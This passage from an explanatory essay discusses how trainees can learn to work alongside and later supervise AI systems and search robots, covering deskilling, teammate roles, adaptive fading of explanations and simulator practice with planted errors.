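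Trainees may never acquire those skills if a machine does the work before they have learned it. Feng and colleagues list deskilling among the gradual harms of AI agents, though they don't measure it. One physician interviewed by Lee and colleagues found the AI tools too opaque to learn from during training, and developed independent judgement in other ways before learning to use them. That order worked well for one person, but future trainees may not be able to follow it in a hospital that lets AI make the first diagnosis in every case.

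People also learn from each other. Lee and colleagues spoke to a restaurant worker who missed talking with managers and coworkers now that an AI system organised the worker's shifts. Those conversations were a chance to ask why the work was done a certain way. A trainee who gets every assignment from a robot's display could lose that chance too, unless somebody makes time for questions.

### Should beginners start as teammates?

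A beginner who works alongside a robot practises at least part of the task. The novices in Paleja's study built the whole house themselves while the robot fetched materials, and they still benefited from a status line. If they had supervised a robot that did all the building, they would mostly have practised monitoring it.

But being a teammate helps a trainee learn only if the trainee does the part of the job they need to learn. Suppose robot 2 decides which heat readings come from people and the trainee clears the rubble. They depend on each other and make a good team, but the trainee learns nothing about heat readings. If the trainee will later have to check the robot's judgement, it would be better for the trainee to judge the doubtful readings now while the robot moves the camera and lists possible causes.

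The middle of a team task can also be a bad time to teach. The physicians in training wanted full explanations, but Paleja's novices gained nothing from a full decision tree while they were building. A trainee who stops to read about hot pipes may delay the crew, so the system can save the full explanation for the debrief.

Research on teaching also suggests how to withdraw this help. The encyclopedia article *Expertise reversal effect* describes worked examples from which the teacher gradually removes steps. With adaptive fading, the teacher removes a step only once learners show they understand it, so faster learners don't get help they no longer need.

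Robot 2 could do something similar by asking the trainee to judge a reading before it shows its own answer. If the trainee gets nine out of ten ordinary readings right, the robot could stop giving reasons for those readings and explain only the unusual ones. Asking first also shows what the trainee can do without help, which nobody can tell from a joint score.

At the apartment block, the coordinator could supervise three robots while a trainee works with the fourth. This avoids giving a beginner sole charge of several robots, although the coordinator also has to watch the trainee. The trainee could then start supervising in a simulator, where an instructor can plant errors and count how many the trainee catches and how many correct reports the trainee rejects. A trainee who catches 15 of 20 planted errors but rejects 5 in every 100 correct reports has only just passed the 74% mark and isn't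 ready to supervise more robots.

This sequence combines findings from different settings, and none of the researchers followed trainees from one role to the other. It also covers only learning the work. The veteran coordinator who first worked with the robots on Monday doesn't need months as a trainee, but could still spend a day beside one, learning what a hot pipe looks like on its display.
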